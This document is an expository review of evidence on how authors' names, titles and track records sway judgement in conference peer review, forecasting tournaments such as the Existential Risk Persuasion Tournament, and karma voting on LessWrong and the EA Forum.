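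Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant gap in the reviewers' scores, which seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' result. But Ibrahim's team had selected papers whose scores fell within a narrow band, which removed most of the difference they might have found.

They also tested whether area chairs held less prestigious authors to a higher standard. If so, these authors' accepted papers should later do better than equally scored papers from top institutions, and their rejected papers should include more good work. Instead, both the accepted and the rejected papers from less prestigious institutions later received fewer citations. The 27 planned comparisons covered citations, novelty and later publication, as well as authors' countries and gender. None of them combined with an acceptance gap to give evidence of a higher standard.

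Area chairs may therefore have used the institution as a reasonably accurate clue to quality. Reputation would then have affected their decisions without biasing them, though double-blind review is meant to prevent any effect of reputation. The test can't rule out bias, because papers from famous institutions may attract more citations than equally good papers from elsewhere. Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for authors' earlier citations, which should reduce this problem but probably doesn't remove it.

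An earlier study found a gap in the opposite direction. *Association between author metadata and acceptance* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) matched borderline ICLR papers from 2017 to 2022 on topic, ratings, the tone of their reviews and other features. Area chairs seemed slightly less likely to accept papers from high-ranking institutions. These papers' odds of acceptance were 0.82 times those of their matches (95% interval 0.67 to 1.00). For a paper with a 50% chance of acceptance, this would be a drop of about 5 percentage points.

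Chen and colleagues defined high-ranking institutions partly by how many papers they had previously published at ICLR. Ibrahim and colleagues used a ranking of computer science departments, and the gap they found almost disappeared when they compared the top 10 with everyone else. Because the results depend so much on how prestige is defined, it is hard to conclude that area chairs consistently favour prestigious authors.

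Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how early preprints affect acceptance by pairing 1,486 ICLR papers that had early preprints with similar papers that didn't. The preprinted papers might still have been better. Better papers should have both higher acceptance rates and more later citations, so the researchers subtracted the two groups' difference in citations from their difference in acceptance. This works only if posting early doesn't itself increase citations within a fixed time after a paper first appears.

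In seven of nine versions of this analysis, the effect on acceptance was below 4 percentage points, and in four it wasn't statistically significant. A small average effect is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' formula, in which gains for some authors cancel losses for others. More relevantly, Elazar and colleagues found no significant difference in the effect between authors with many and few citations, or between higher- and lower-ranked institutions, but they had too few papers to detect a modest one. Even with the pairs divided into only two equal groups, the effect of a preprint would have to differ between the groups by roughly 7 percentage points to be significant. They could easily have missed a difference of 3 points, like the one in Ibrahim and colleagues' results.

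### Whether names improve the judgement

If an author's name is useful evidence of quality, reviewers who see it should be better at predicting which papers will succeed. Two experiments outside computer science tested this by giving the same submissions to some reviewers with authors' names and to others without them.

The Society for Judgment and Decision Making compared blinded and unblinded review using 530 submissions to its conference. Timothy Pleskac and colleagues report mixed effects on fairness in the journal version, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (*Management Science*, 2025). Showing names favoured submissions with senior co-authors and put Asian first authors at a disadvantage compared with White ones. It also favoured first authors who were PhD students or research scientists, so hiding names would not have helped every junior researcher. Male first authors scored slightly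 higher than female first authors under both systems, and the gap was somewhat larger when names were hidden.

The two systems were about equally reliable, and neither was very reliable. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions under one system were also top-rated under the other. Since about a fifth of submissions earned a talk, chance would produce an overlap of about 20%. According to UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025), Pleskac said disagreement between reviewers was by far the biggest effect the team measured. The team recommended hiding names and using a lottery to choose among the best submissions.

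Ratings from the two systems also predicted later publication and the quality of poster presentations about equally well. Among submissions accepted as talks, neither the ratings nor the authors' characteristics predicted the quality of the talk.

Haruka Uchida ran a similar experiment at a computational neuroscience conference, with 657 submissions and 245 reviewers. According to CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025), hiding names removed the gap in acceptance rates between students and more senior researchers, and reduced the gap in scores between top-20 universities and others. Uchida followed the submissions for five years and found that blind scores predicted citations and publication just as well as scores from reviewers who saw the names.

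These results suggest that the names added little useful information. Citations and publication may favour famous authors, so reviewers who saw names should have had an advantage in predicting these outcomes, but their predictions were no better.

Uchida also asked reviewers what they expected to happen to the submissions. They were too pessimistic about students' papers and expected students to give worse talks. Together these beliefs explained the whole student gap, but not the gap between institutions, which looked more like a simple preference for prestigious ones. The reviewers read only an abstract and a two-page summary, so names might matter differently when they have a full paper.

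The Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science conference tried a compromise in 2023, revealing a paper's authors to each reviewer after the reviewer had submitted a first review. Shah analysed 451 reviews that other people's reviews could not have influenced. Reviewers changed their score in 7.1% of them, and the changes were almost unrelated to the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers knew that someone would analyse their changes, and people may be reluctant to revise a verdict they have just written. Even so, the result suggests that a name may have much less influence on someone who has already judged the work.

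### Why the effects differ so much in size

The Nobel laureate's name roughly tripled the odds of a favourable recommendation, while the ICLR studies found differences of a few percentage points or a fraction of a rating point. One reason is that every reviewer of the laureate's version saw his name, but many reviewers and area chairs at ICLR never learned who the authors were.

The top-university effect at WSDM, a 1.58-fold increase in the odds, would raise a paper's chance from 50% to about 61%. If only 30% of area chairs recognised who wrote a preprinted paper and responded that strongly, the average increase would be about 3.4 points, the same as the gap Ibrahim and colleagues found. Nobody has measured how many area chairs recognise the authors, so the close match is partly luck, but a fairly strong response to names could produce a small average increase.

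The authors compared also differ less in reputation than the laureate and the junior co-author did. At WSDM, 57 people counted as famous, and the ICLR studies mostly ranked institutions, each of which employs both well-known and unknown researchers.

The finance paper was also borderline, since about half its reviewers recommended rejection when they saw no name. Tripling the odds raises a 50% chance to 75%, but it raises a 5% chance to only 14% and a 95% chance to 98%. A study of every paper at a conference includes many that would almost certainly succeed or fail whoever wrote them. Ibrahim and colleagues focused on borderline papers, which removes most of this difference, so their small gap probably comes more from how few area chairs knew the authors.

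The reviewers of the laureate's paper may also have been unusually sensitive to names. The WSDM estimates, which cover 500 papers, are well below a tripling.

Most readers on LessWrong and the EA Forum see the author's name before they start reading, as did the WSDM reviewers who were shown names. WSDM's odds multipliers are therefore probably a better starting guess for these forums than the small average effects from ICLR, where names were officially hidden.

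## Forecasting tournaments: whether readers weigh track records, titles or reasons

A forecast can be scored once the event has happened or failed to happen. After enough forecasts, a forecaster's reputation can rest on their score, and researchers can compare how much people trust the forecaster with how much trust the score justifies. In studies of peer review, by contrast, researchers have to use citations or later publication as a stand-in for quality, because nobody can say for certain which borderline conference papers deserved acceptance.

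### What a score measures

On the version of the Brier score that *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes, 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance gets one of two scores:

- If it happens: (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125
- If it doesn't: (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125

Forecasters can't expect to gain by exaggerating. Lower scores are better, and someone who believes 75% and says so will score 0.375 on average if they are right about the odds, compared with 0.5 if they say either 100% or 50%. Forum votes lack this property, and readers may well reward a bold prediction more than an honest 75%.

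Average scores can still mislead, because people choose which questions to answer and when. Questions get easier as the deadline approaches, so a person who forecasts in the last week will usually score better than an equally skilled person who forecasts three months earlier. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, compared three ways of correcting for these differences. The simplest scores each forecaster relative to others on the same question. The second also adjusts for timing, and the third gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

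A leaderboard that skips these adjustments partly measures who forecasts late and who picks easy questions.

### How well past accuracy predicts future accuracy

Himmelstein and colleagues used data from a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency ran in 2018. The 326 volunteers in their main sample forecast some or all of 188 geopolitical questions, such as who would win Mexico's presidential election. Forecasters' accuracy on the earlier half of the questions correlated with their accuracy on the later half at 0.36 to 0.40, depending on the measure. In the 2019 season, with 547 paid participants who answered more questions each, the correlation was 0.54 on the simplest measure and 0.60 on the one that adjusted for timing.

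These correlations show skill, but also a lot of luck. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 means that when two forecasters are picked at random, the one who did better in the first half has about a 63% chance of doing better in the second. With a correlation of 0.6, the chance rises to 70%. A forecaster in the top 2% over a short record like the volunteers' should therefore expect to finish around the top fifth next time.

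Before forecasters have track records, other information about them helps a little in predicting their accuracy. The volunteers' scores on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge, together with their age, gender and education, explained about 14% of the differences in accuracy between them. Political knowledge accounted for very little of that and education for almost half, so a degree is weak evidence that a forecaster will be accurate.

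Past performance became more informative than all of these once 20 questions had resolved. By then, the average forecaster had made about 36 forecasts, counting revisions. At first, past performance was useful mainly because it included the number of forecasts a person had made. Accuracy became the better guide only after about 40 questions. With 80 questions resolved, all the information together explained 34% of the differences between forecasters on the simplest measure of accuracy and 57% on the most elaborate.

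Someone who predicts what AI will be like in 2040 may never build a long track record on that subject. Readers have to rely on the forecaster's credentials, record on other questions, or reasons.

### An analyst and a taxi driver

People seem to judge forecasters on much shorter records. Önkal, Gönül and colleagues write in *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting* (2017) that a good reputation can disappear after very few inaccurate forecasts, citing an experiment by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) that used general-knowledge questions. They also describe research in which an adviser's confidence influenced people more than accuracy did, and a later experiment in which feedback on accuracy had more influence than confidence.

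Önkal and colleagues ran four experiments of their own to separate an adviser's record from the adviser's title. Participants saw a chart of a real but unnamed Turkish stock and forecast its price for the following week. They then saw an adviser's forecast and could revise their own. Everyone in an experiment got the same advice, and the researchers measured how far they moved towards it:

advice shift = (final forecast − first forecast) / (advice − first forecast)

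If a participant first forecasts 100, the adviser says 110 and the participant changes to 104, the shift is 0.4, or 40% of the way to the adviser's number.

In the first experiment, 107 business students looked at 12 practice stocks. Some saw an adviser whose average error on these stocks was about 3%, others saw one whose average error was about 15%, and the rest saw no adviser until later. On the next 12 stocks, students moved their estimates 42% of the way towards the adviser's if the adviser had a good record, and 18% of the way if the adviser had a poor record or none.

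A bad record did no more harm than having none, which seems odd. However, the three groups hardly differed on a measure that ignores the direction of revisions. The students with the inaccurate adviser revised their forecasts often, but not consistently towards the advice.

The second experiment replaced the record with a title. Students moved 47% of the way toward the advice when it came from "a well-known financial analyst", 40% when it had no source and 24% when it came from a taxi driver. The analyst's advantage over the unsigned advice could easily be chance. Most of the effect seems to come from the taxi driver's title lowering trust, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance on this measure.

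Such figures can vary widely between experiments. The two experiments each included a group that received the same unsigned advice about the same stocks, but one group moved 18% of the way toward the advice and the other 40%. The first group had already seen how 12 stocks performed, which may have made them more confident in their own forecasts.

The last two experiments combined a title with a record. One used 65 students and the other used 82 professionals from fields such as banking, energy and defence:

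| Adviser | Students' shift | Professionals' shift |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst with a good record | 46% | 45% |
| Analyst with a poor record | 15% | 36% |
| Taxi driver with a good record | 31% | 34% |
| Taxi driver with a poor record | 16% | 25% |

Önkal and colleagues conclude that students ignored the title once they had seen the record, while professionals used both. On average, though, the analyst's title had a similar effect on both, adding 7 percentage points among students and 11 among professionals. Only the effect among professionals was statistically significant, but with about 16 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 7 points. Students and professionals differed more clearly in how they used the record, since a good one added 23 points among students and only 9 among professionals.

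The professionals gave an analyst with a terrible record about as much weight as a taxi driver with an excellent one. The analyst's "90%" ranges had contained the actual price only 2 times out of 12, when they should have contained it about 11 times. Perhaps the professionals knew that luck explains many good runs in the stock market. If so, they had reason to discount the analyst's title as well as the driver's record.

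These averages leave out forecasts that moved away from the advice or overshot it, which made up about 28% of the professionals' forecasts and 11% of the students'. The advisers also gave no reasons, so the experiments show how people weigh a title against a record, but not whether a good argument would have made either less important.

### Anonymous panels

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, lets experts exchange reasons without knowing whose they are. Panel members answer separately, and a coordinator sends everyone an anonymous summary of their answers and arguments. They then revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity should make it harder for the most senior person to dominate, and it lets people change their minds without embarrassment.

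The students' reaction to unsigned advice suggests that a panel wouldn't lose much by hiding an analyst's title, and that members with unimpressive titles would get a fairer hearing. But a Delphi panel also hides track records, which can be useful evidence. A coordinator could keep that evidence by showing each anonymous member's past score beside their forecast.

The effect of anonymity is hard to isolate by comparing Delphi panels with ordinary meetings, because Delphi also adds rounds of revision and prevents participants from talking over each other. A cleaner experiment would use the Delphi procedure for every panel and show names to a random half of the panels.

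### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Accurate forecasters are of little use if they persuade nobody, a problem that *Do People Listen to Cassandra?* (2025) examines for geopolitical forecasts. In AI safety, researchers ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022 to try to get two groups with different claims to authority to persuade each other. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, whom an earlier project had picked out for their accuracy on short-run geopolitical questions, or experts who had published or worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change.

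Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, explained its four stages in *#200*, an episode of the *80,000 Hours* podcast (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the last stage each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

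Participants knew from the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, that the tournament would bring the two groups together. They seem to have known much less about each other as individuals. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant described the team as "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whom *The Extinction Tournament* quotes, knew of only a small fraction of the participants. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and felt as knowledgeable about AI risk as the experts on the team.

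Participants could still invoke famous names in their arguments. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was just one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and the two argued without making progress. In other discussions, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate revised the forecast.

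### How little the groups moved

At the start of the tournament, the AI experts gave a 6% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.5%. By the end, these figures had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had halved, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve.

If the two groups had treated each other as equally good judges, as Lewis's argument for modesty recommends, both should have ended up somewhere between their starting figures. The plain average of those figures was about 3.3%, and an average based on ratios, which suits small probabilities better, was about 1.7%. Both groups lowered their estimates, which brought the experts closer to these averages and took the superforecasters further away.

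Even the experts' change may not be due to persuasion. Karger mentioned that AI safety was getting more attention in the news at the time, which might have reassured them. According to a commenter on the announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the most worried experts were most likely to leave, the group's estimate could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

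Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side substantially changed the other's views. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing score. Consistent with this, participants who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried others were.

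Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast, often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by the time it came. This participant also found others' notes hasty and hard to follow. Another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complicated subjects and wished for calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the persuasion too thinly over 59 questions.

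A smaller follow-up in 2023 makes the format a less convincing explanation. It brought together 22 people, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Those very concerned about AI put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the two groups largely understood each other's arguments but had hardly converged. Even the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

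The two groups disagreed partly about timing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

The XPT is a poor test of individual reputation because participants were anonymous, but it provides some evidence about titles. Participants knew that the other group had either expert knowledge or an excellent record, and this wasn't enough to make them adopt its view. People may defer less when they have a respected title of their own, so an ordinary forum reader might have reacted differently to the same two groups.

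### Which group was more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend.

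Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The figures below are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
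| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, they would together favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so together they are probably not much stronger evidence than a single result.

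The Brier score makes this difference look small. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, 8.6% on the Olympiad scores 1.67 and 2.3% scores 1.91, both close to the worst possible score of 2. Readers who want to know which group was less wrong about AI may learn more from the probabilities than from the groups' average scores.

The experts' advantage on AI may come from optimism rather than greater knowledge of AI. Perhaps people who choose to specialise in a technology tend to expect more from it, which would make their forecasts look better when it does well. Experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, but were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50.

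### Deferring to experts or superforecasters

People are called superforecasters for their record on questions that mostly resolved within a year or two, and experts for their publications or jobs. In the XPT, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. When readers see that experts are more worried about AI than superforecasters, they may therefore be seeing a difference between communities as much as a difference in knowledge.

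The accuracy results give little reason to prefer one title in general, but some reason to put more weight on AI experts when forecasting how soon AI will pass a particular test. Specialists' advantage also depended on the topic in *Long range subjective probability* (2016), an older study of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting changes to national borders.

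Short-run accuracy doesn't help readers choose between superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risks. A reader therefore can't infer that AI risk is low from a superforecaster's good record, or that it is high from an expert's better guess about the Olympiad. A commenter on the announcement named a few forecasters outside the tournament with very strong records and higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but added that such a small, hand-picked sample proves little.

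Karger warned against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates. Some superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks were negligible, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part. Karger advised checking whether a decision would change depending on which group's estimate one used. If it would, it is more sensible to treat the answer as uncertain than to pick the group with the better title.

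The figures may also depend on how researchers ask the question. In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. Experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the answer format, as an employee of the institute argued, but nobody had tested them when the results came out, so an expert estimate of 3% may be less precise than it sounds.

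### Following the crowd on Metaculus

On Metaculus, the community forecast may have more influence than any individual's name. Users can usually see it, and those who want a good score will often do better by copying it than by trusting their own analysis. In the XPT, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

Some herding is also likely, judging by the advice experiments. Students moved 18% to 40% of the way towards a single forecast from an unknown source, and the combined view of hundreds of people should carry more weight. The XPT is evidence against herding, since its participants' views barely converged even after they saw other teams' forecasts in the last stage. But nobody can score their forecasts for 2100 for decades, while Metaculus users know that many of their forecasts will be scored soon. Herding may therefore be stronger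 on questions about next year's AI models than on questions about extinction.

Copying other forecasters can improve a person's own forecast while making the crowd's average less accurate. If 100 forecasters make independent errors of similar size, the error of their average is typically about a tenth of one person's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, the average's error is about 46% of one person's, roughly what five independent forecasters would achieve. A reader who sees that hundreds of people have contributed to a forecast may therefore trust it too much.

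Herding is difficult to detect in the public record. Forecasts on a question often move together because everyone has read the same news, and a late forecast close to the crowd's may come from someone who reached the same conclusion alone. A platform could test for herding by hiding the crowd forecast from a random half of users and comparing how closely the two groups' forecasts cluster.

A platform could also ask users for a forecast before showing them the crowd's, let them revise it, and score the two forecasts separately. This would help readers judge individual forecasters too, because someone who regularly copies the crowd can build a good record without any insight of their own. Such a record gives readers little reason to defer to that person on a new question before a crowd has formed.

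## Votes and surveys from AI safety forums

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum that hid or changed authors' names and measured how readers responded. There also seems to be no study in which raters scored the quality of posts without seeing the names. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion *Do Anglo EAs care less about the opinions of non-Anglo EAs?* suggested collecting such ratings. The commenter also suggested having one writer publish similar posts under randomly assigned pseudonyms, but worried that this would mean experimenting on readers without their consent.

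### Gwern's coin flips

In February 2012 a LessWrong user noticed that the first comment on many of the site's top posts began with "upvoted". Another user replied that a good post might attract both votes and comments like that. In *LW anchoring experiment*, Gwern tried to find out whether the comments themselves affected the votes.

Gwern opened a second account called Rhwawn and wrote some genuine comments from it so that it would look ordinary. Gwern then flipped a coin to decide whether to comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" on a new post from that account, adding a stock reason such as "very interesting" for an upvote or "not enough math" for a downvote. A month later Gwern recorded the post's karma. Rhwawn never voted on the posts, although *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment* describes the test as if the account had.

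Gwern also invited eight other frequent posters to take part and shared Rhwawn's password with those who replied. The experiment was supposed to last a year, but Gwern stopped in September 2012, partly because writing enough real comments to disguise Rhwawn had become a chore.

By then there were 17 posts. The nine that received criticism averaged 20.8 karma, and the eight that received praise averaged 44.0. One praised post, by the popular writer Scott Alexander, had 120 karma, and without it the praised posts' average falls to 33.1. Gwern used a rank test, which a single extreme post can't distort much. It gave a p value of 0.11 with Alexander's post and 0.20 without it, so the gap could easily be chance.

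The experiment was far too small to settle the question. By a rough calculation from the spread in Gwern's data, it would have needed nearly 300 posts for an 80% chance of detecting the 25% gain that Muchnik and colleagues found on a news site.

Rhwawn's critical comments averaged about −6.4 karma and the favourable ones about −0.3, though both were equally lazy. Gwern concluded that LessWrong was hostile to badly thought-out criticism but not to empty praise. An obscure account may therefore need to argue more carefully when it criticises a post than when it compliments one. Because Rhwawn wrote all the comments, we don't know whether readers would have been kinder to the same lazy criticism from a well-known user. The downvotes may also have hidden the critical comments and so weakened their effect on the posts.

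The test bears on names only indirectly, because authors with many followers are more likely to get early praise.

### How karma becomes voting power

LessWrong users can cast a normal vote with one click or a strong vote by holding the button down. According to the site's guide to voting, by jimrandomh and others, the value of each depends on the voter's karma:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
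|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The EA Forum adopted almost the same scale for weighting votes by karma when it moved to LessWrong's software in 2018. According to its *EA Forum 2.0 Initial Announcement*, no user yet had enough karma for a normal vote worth more than 2 points.

Since *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), LessWrong has also automatically applied an author's normal vote to their own comments and their strong vote to their own posts. A post by someone with 10,000 karma therefore starts with 9 points, while a newcomer's post starts with 1. Comparisons of karma between known and unknown authors should subtract these automatic points.

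Vote weighting can widen the gap further. Suppose a newcomer and an author with 10,000 karma each get ten upvotes on a post. If the newcomer's voters all have less than 1,000 karma and cast normal votes, the newcomer's post ends up with 11 points. If the other author's voters all have more than 1,000 karma, their normal votes bring that post to 29 points. It would reach 43 if two of those voters had 10,000 karma and used strong votes. Votes are private, and nobody seems to have published data on whether users with high karma vote for each other this much.

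Points from votes add to the author's karma, which can strengthen the author's own votes. In *Revisiting the karma system*, Arepo (2022) complained that this lets a small group decide what everyone sees on the EA Forum. Upvotes on that post gave Arepo enough karma for a stronger vote.

The scale limits this feedback. An author who goes from 1,000 to 10,000 karma gains only 3 points on a strong vote and nothing on a normal one. In the replies to a 2025 poll about the system, Knight Lee imagined two factions of 67 and 33 people who upvote only their own side. If voting power grew in proportion to karma, the larger faction's advantage would keep growing. On the actual scale, if the larger faction's members passed 1,000 karma first, their normal votes would outweigh the smaller faction's by about four to one. The ratio would fall back to two to one once the smaller faction caught up, but that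 would never happen if its members gave up because nobody saw their posts.

Czynski (2021), in *Weighted Voting Delenda Est*, was more worried about what readers learn from weighted voting. Czynski argued that it extends the influence of respected users from what they write to whatever they endorse, and makes everyone assume that the big names are right. Czynski's mildest proposed remedy was to sort posts by unweighted votes. A user who believed they had been the first to suggest weighted voting on LessWrong called the effect Czynski described a big downside and was embarrassed not to have foreseen it, but thought the benefits might still outweigh it.

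### The case for weighted votes

A commenter in *Vote Strength* recalls that LessWrong introduced weighted voting partly to stop waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture. If everyone's vote counted equally, a post that became popular elsewhere could bring in hundreds of voters who had never read anything else on the forum. Weighted voting also gives people less reason to open fake accounts and vote for themselves.

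Supporters also think that people with high karma are better judges. In *Poll*, Howard (2025) asked EA Forum users whether vote power should grow with karma. Toby Tremlett answered that karma was an imperfect but helpful measure of how useful a writer had been, and usually agreed with the votes when a post fell below zero. When Arepo raised the issue three years earlier, Stefan Schubert wanted the differences in vote power to be even larger, arguing that the best-informed users' opinions were the most informative.

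Karma is a doubtful measure of how well informed a user is. Schubert thought it rewarded quantity too much. MichaelStJules, then one of the users with the most karma, attributed that rank mainly to writing many comments that got one or two upvotes each.

Strong votes also give more influence to people who are willing to use them often. Jason, whose strong vote was worth 9 points, pointed out in the replies to Howard that a user with far less karma could affect totals more by casting strong votes more often. In Jason's example, nine people each give a comment a normal 2-point upvote, while three others cast strong downvotes worth 9, 8 and 7 points. The comment ends up at −6 even though three-quarters of the voters liked it, and that majority can't tell that they should have used strong votes too.

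Defenders replied that they rarely see good posts buried. One argued that an entrenched elite would have left more evidence after so many years, and that controversial posts still change people's minds. Bob Jacobs objected that the people who answer such polls are those who stayed, and said the karma system had largely driven Jacobs away from the forum. Habryka, who runs LessWrong, told Arepo's readers that its most active voters tend to use a page listing all posts, where a negative score attracts slightly more attention than a low positive one. One early strong downvote may therefore do less harm on LessWrong than critics fear. The same may not be true of the EA Forum, where MichaelStJules and Arepo both said they seldom look past the front page.

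A forum could test some of this without an experiment. Linch suggested comparing how posts rank with weighted and unweighted votes, but noted that it would be hard to say which ranking was right. One possible yardstick is the EA Forum's Decade Review, in which users looked back and voted on the most valuable posts. *Improving Karma* found a correlation of 0.47 between posts' ranks in that review and their ranks by inflation-adjusted karma. Over half of the top 150 posts in the review weren't among the 371 with the most karma. If a simple count of voters matched the review better than weighted karma did, the case for weights would be weaker. But voters in the review also knew who had written each post, so any bias towards famous authors could affect both rankings.

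### Tools that hide names

LessWrong readers who distrust their own reactions to authors' names have been able to hide those names since 2009, the site's first year. That year, a user wrote a browser script called the "anti-kibitzer" that hid authors and scores until the reader clicked a button. The user soon found good arguments in comments by people they had been too quick to dismiss as trolls.

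LessWrong later added a similar built-in feature, lost it when the site moved to new software, and now has a setting that hides usernames until the reader hovers over them. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading both forums, has a button that hides names and scores. Hiding both completely is difficult. Users of *LessWrong v2.0 Anti-Kibitzer (hides comment authors and vote counts)* reported that names on the front page stayed visible for about three seconds before the script removed them. The order of the comments also showed which had the most votes.

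*Modesty and diversity* suggests that readers use these tools to read, vote and comment without seeing any names. They then reveal the names, use them to form their overall view of the topic, and update their opinions of the people involved. This is a practical version of Lewis's advice to keep two credences.

Few readers are likely to hide names and scores themselves, so TurnTrout wanted LessWrong to move both below the text by default and to hide scores for the first hour. A commenter proposed that only people who hadn't seen a comment's score should be able to vote on it, or that their votes should count for more. The commenter argued that someone who relies on other people's opinions to judge a comment adds nothing by voting.

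The usual reply is that names help readers decide what to read, but names also help readers understand it. In the discussion of TurnTrout's proposal, a member of LessWrong's team said that a comment reads very differently when the post's author wrote it. Another user hid these signals after joining the site, lost much of their motivation to read anything, and switched them back on after about a week. They thought this was probably a bad sign about why they had been reading.

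Authors remain responsible for their posts even if readers see their names only after voting. Some people argue that names keep writers accountable. When an EA Forum user asked for a way to hide authors, one objection was that anonymous people find it easy to write fringe or harmful things. That is a reason for authors to sign their posts, but a weak reason for readers to see the names before they vote.

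Tools that hide authors' names could also produce data. A commenter in *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status* wondered whether LessWrong could compare votes by users who hide authors' names with votes by users who see them, but feared that this might reveal individual votes if few people used the feature. The two groups would also differ in other ways, so it would be better to follow the same people before and after they changed the setting, and check whether they gave a smaller share of their upvotes to well-known authors while names were hidden. Even this would be imperfect, because people may change their reading habits at the same time as the setting.

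### Surveys of deference on AI timelines

Votes don't show whose opinions people adopt. In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum answered a survey about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach some very advanced level. Respondents were asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most (Clarke, 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*).

The two most common answers were "myself", which respondents often called their inside view, and Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy and had published a long, detailed forecast. Each came up at least twice as often as any lower-ranked answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each named about twice as often as anyone further down. Giving 3 points for a first choice, 2 for a second and 1 for a third changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

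Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Cotra's forecasting model into one cluster because they rely on similar assumptions. A respondent who named three people from this cluster may have been relying on one line of reasoning. Some less prominent people on the list probably also deferred to members of the main clusters, so the survey may understate how concentrated opinion was.

Respondents gave the Metaculus forecasts and surveys of AI researchers less weight than Clarke had expected. Clarke approved, partly because many researchers in those surveys had given inconsistent answers and few had any training in forecasting. A commenter noted that the research group Epoch had chosen differently, giving more weight to Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety, and less to Cotra. The forum users may have favored people who had explained their reasoning at length over forecasters whose past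 predictions had been scored. The question's wording may also have influenced them, since asking "whom" you defer to invites a person's name.

Anyone could take the survey, and Clarke warns that the sample probably doesn't represent the users of either forum. The survey also didn't measure how much weight respondents gave each name. Someone who changed their forecast by a year because of Cotra could have given the same answer as someone who copied Cotra's entire forecast.

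The number of people who named themselves is especially hard to interpret. Clarke suspected some did so because having an inside view is "cool", and a commenter suggested the survey showed whom people *claim* to defer to. One respondent later admitted they might have claimed an inside view when they had mostly picked up their beliefs from the people around them.

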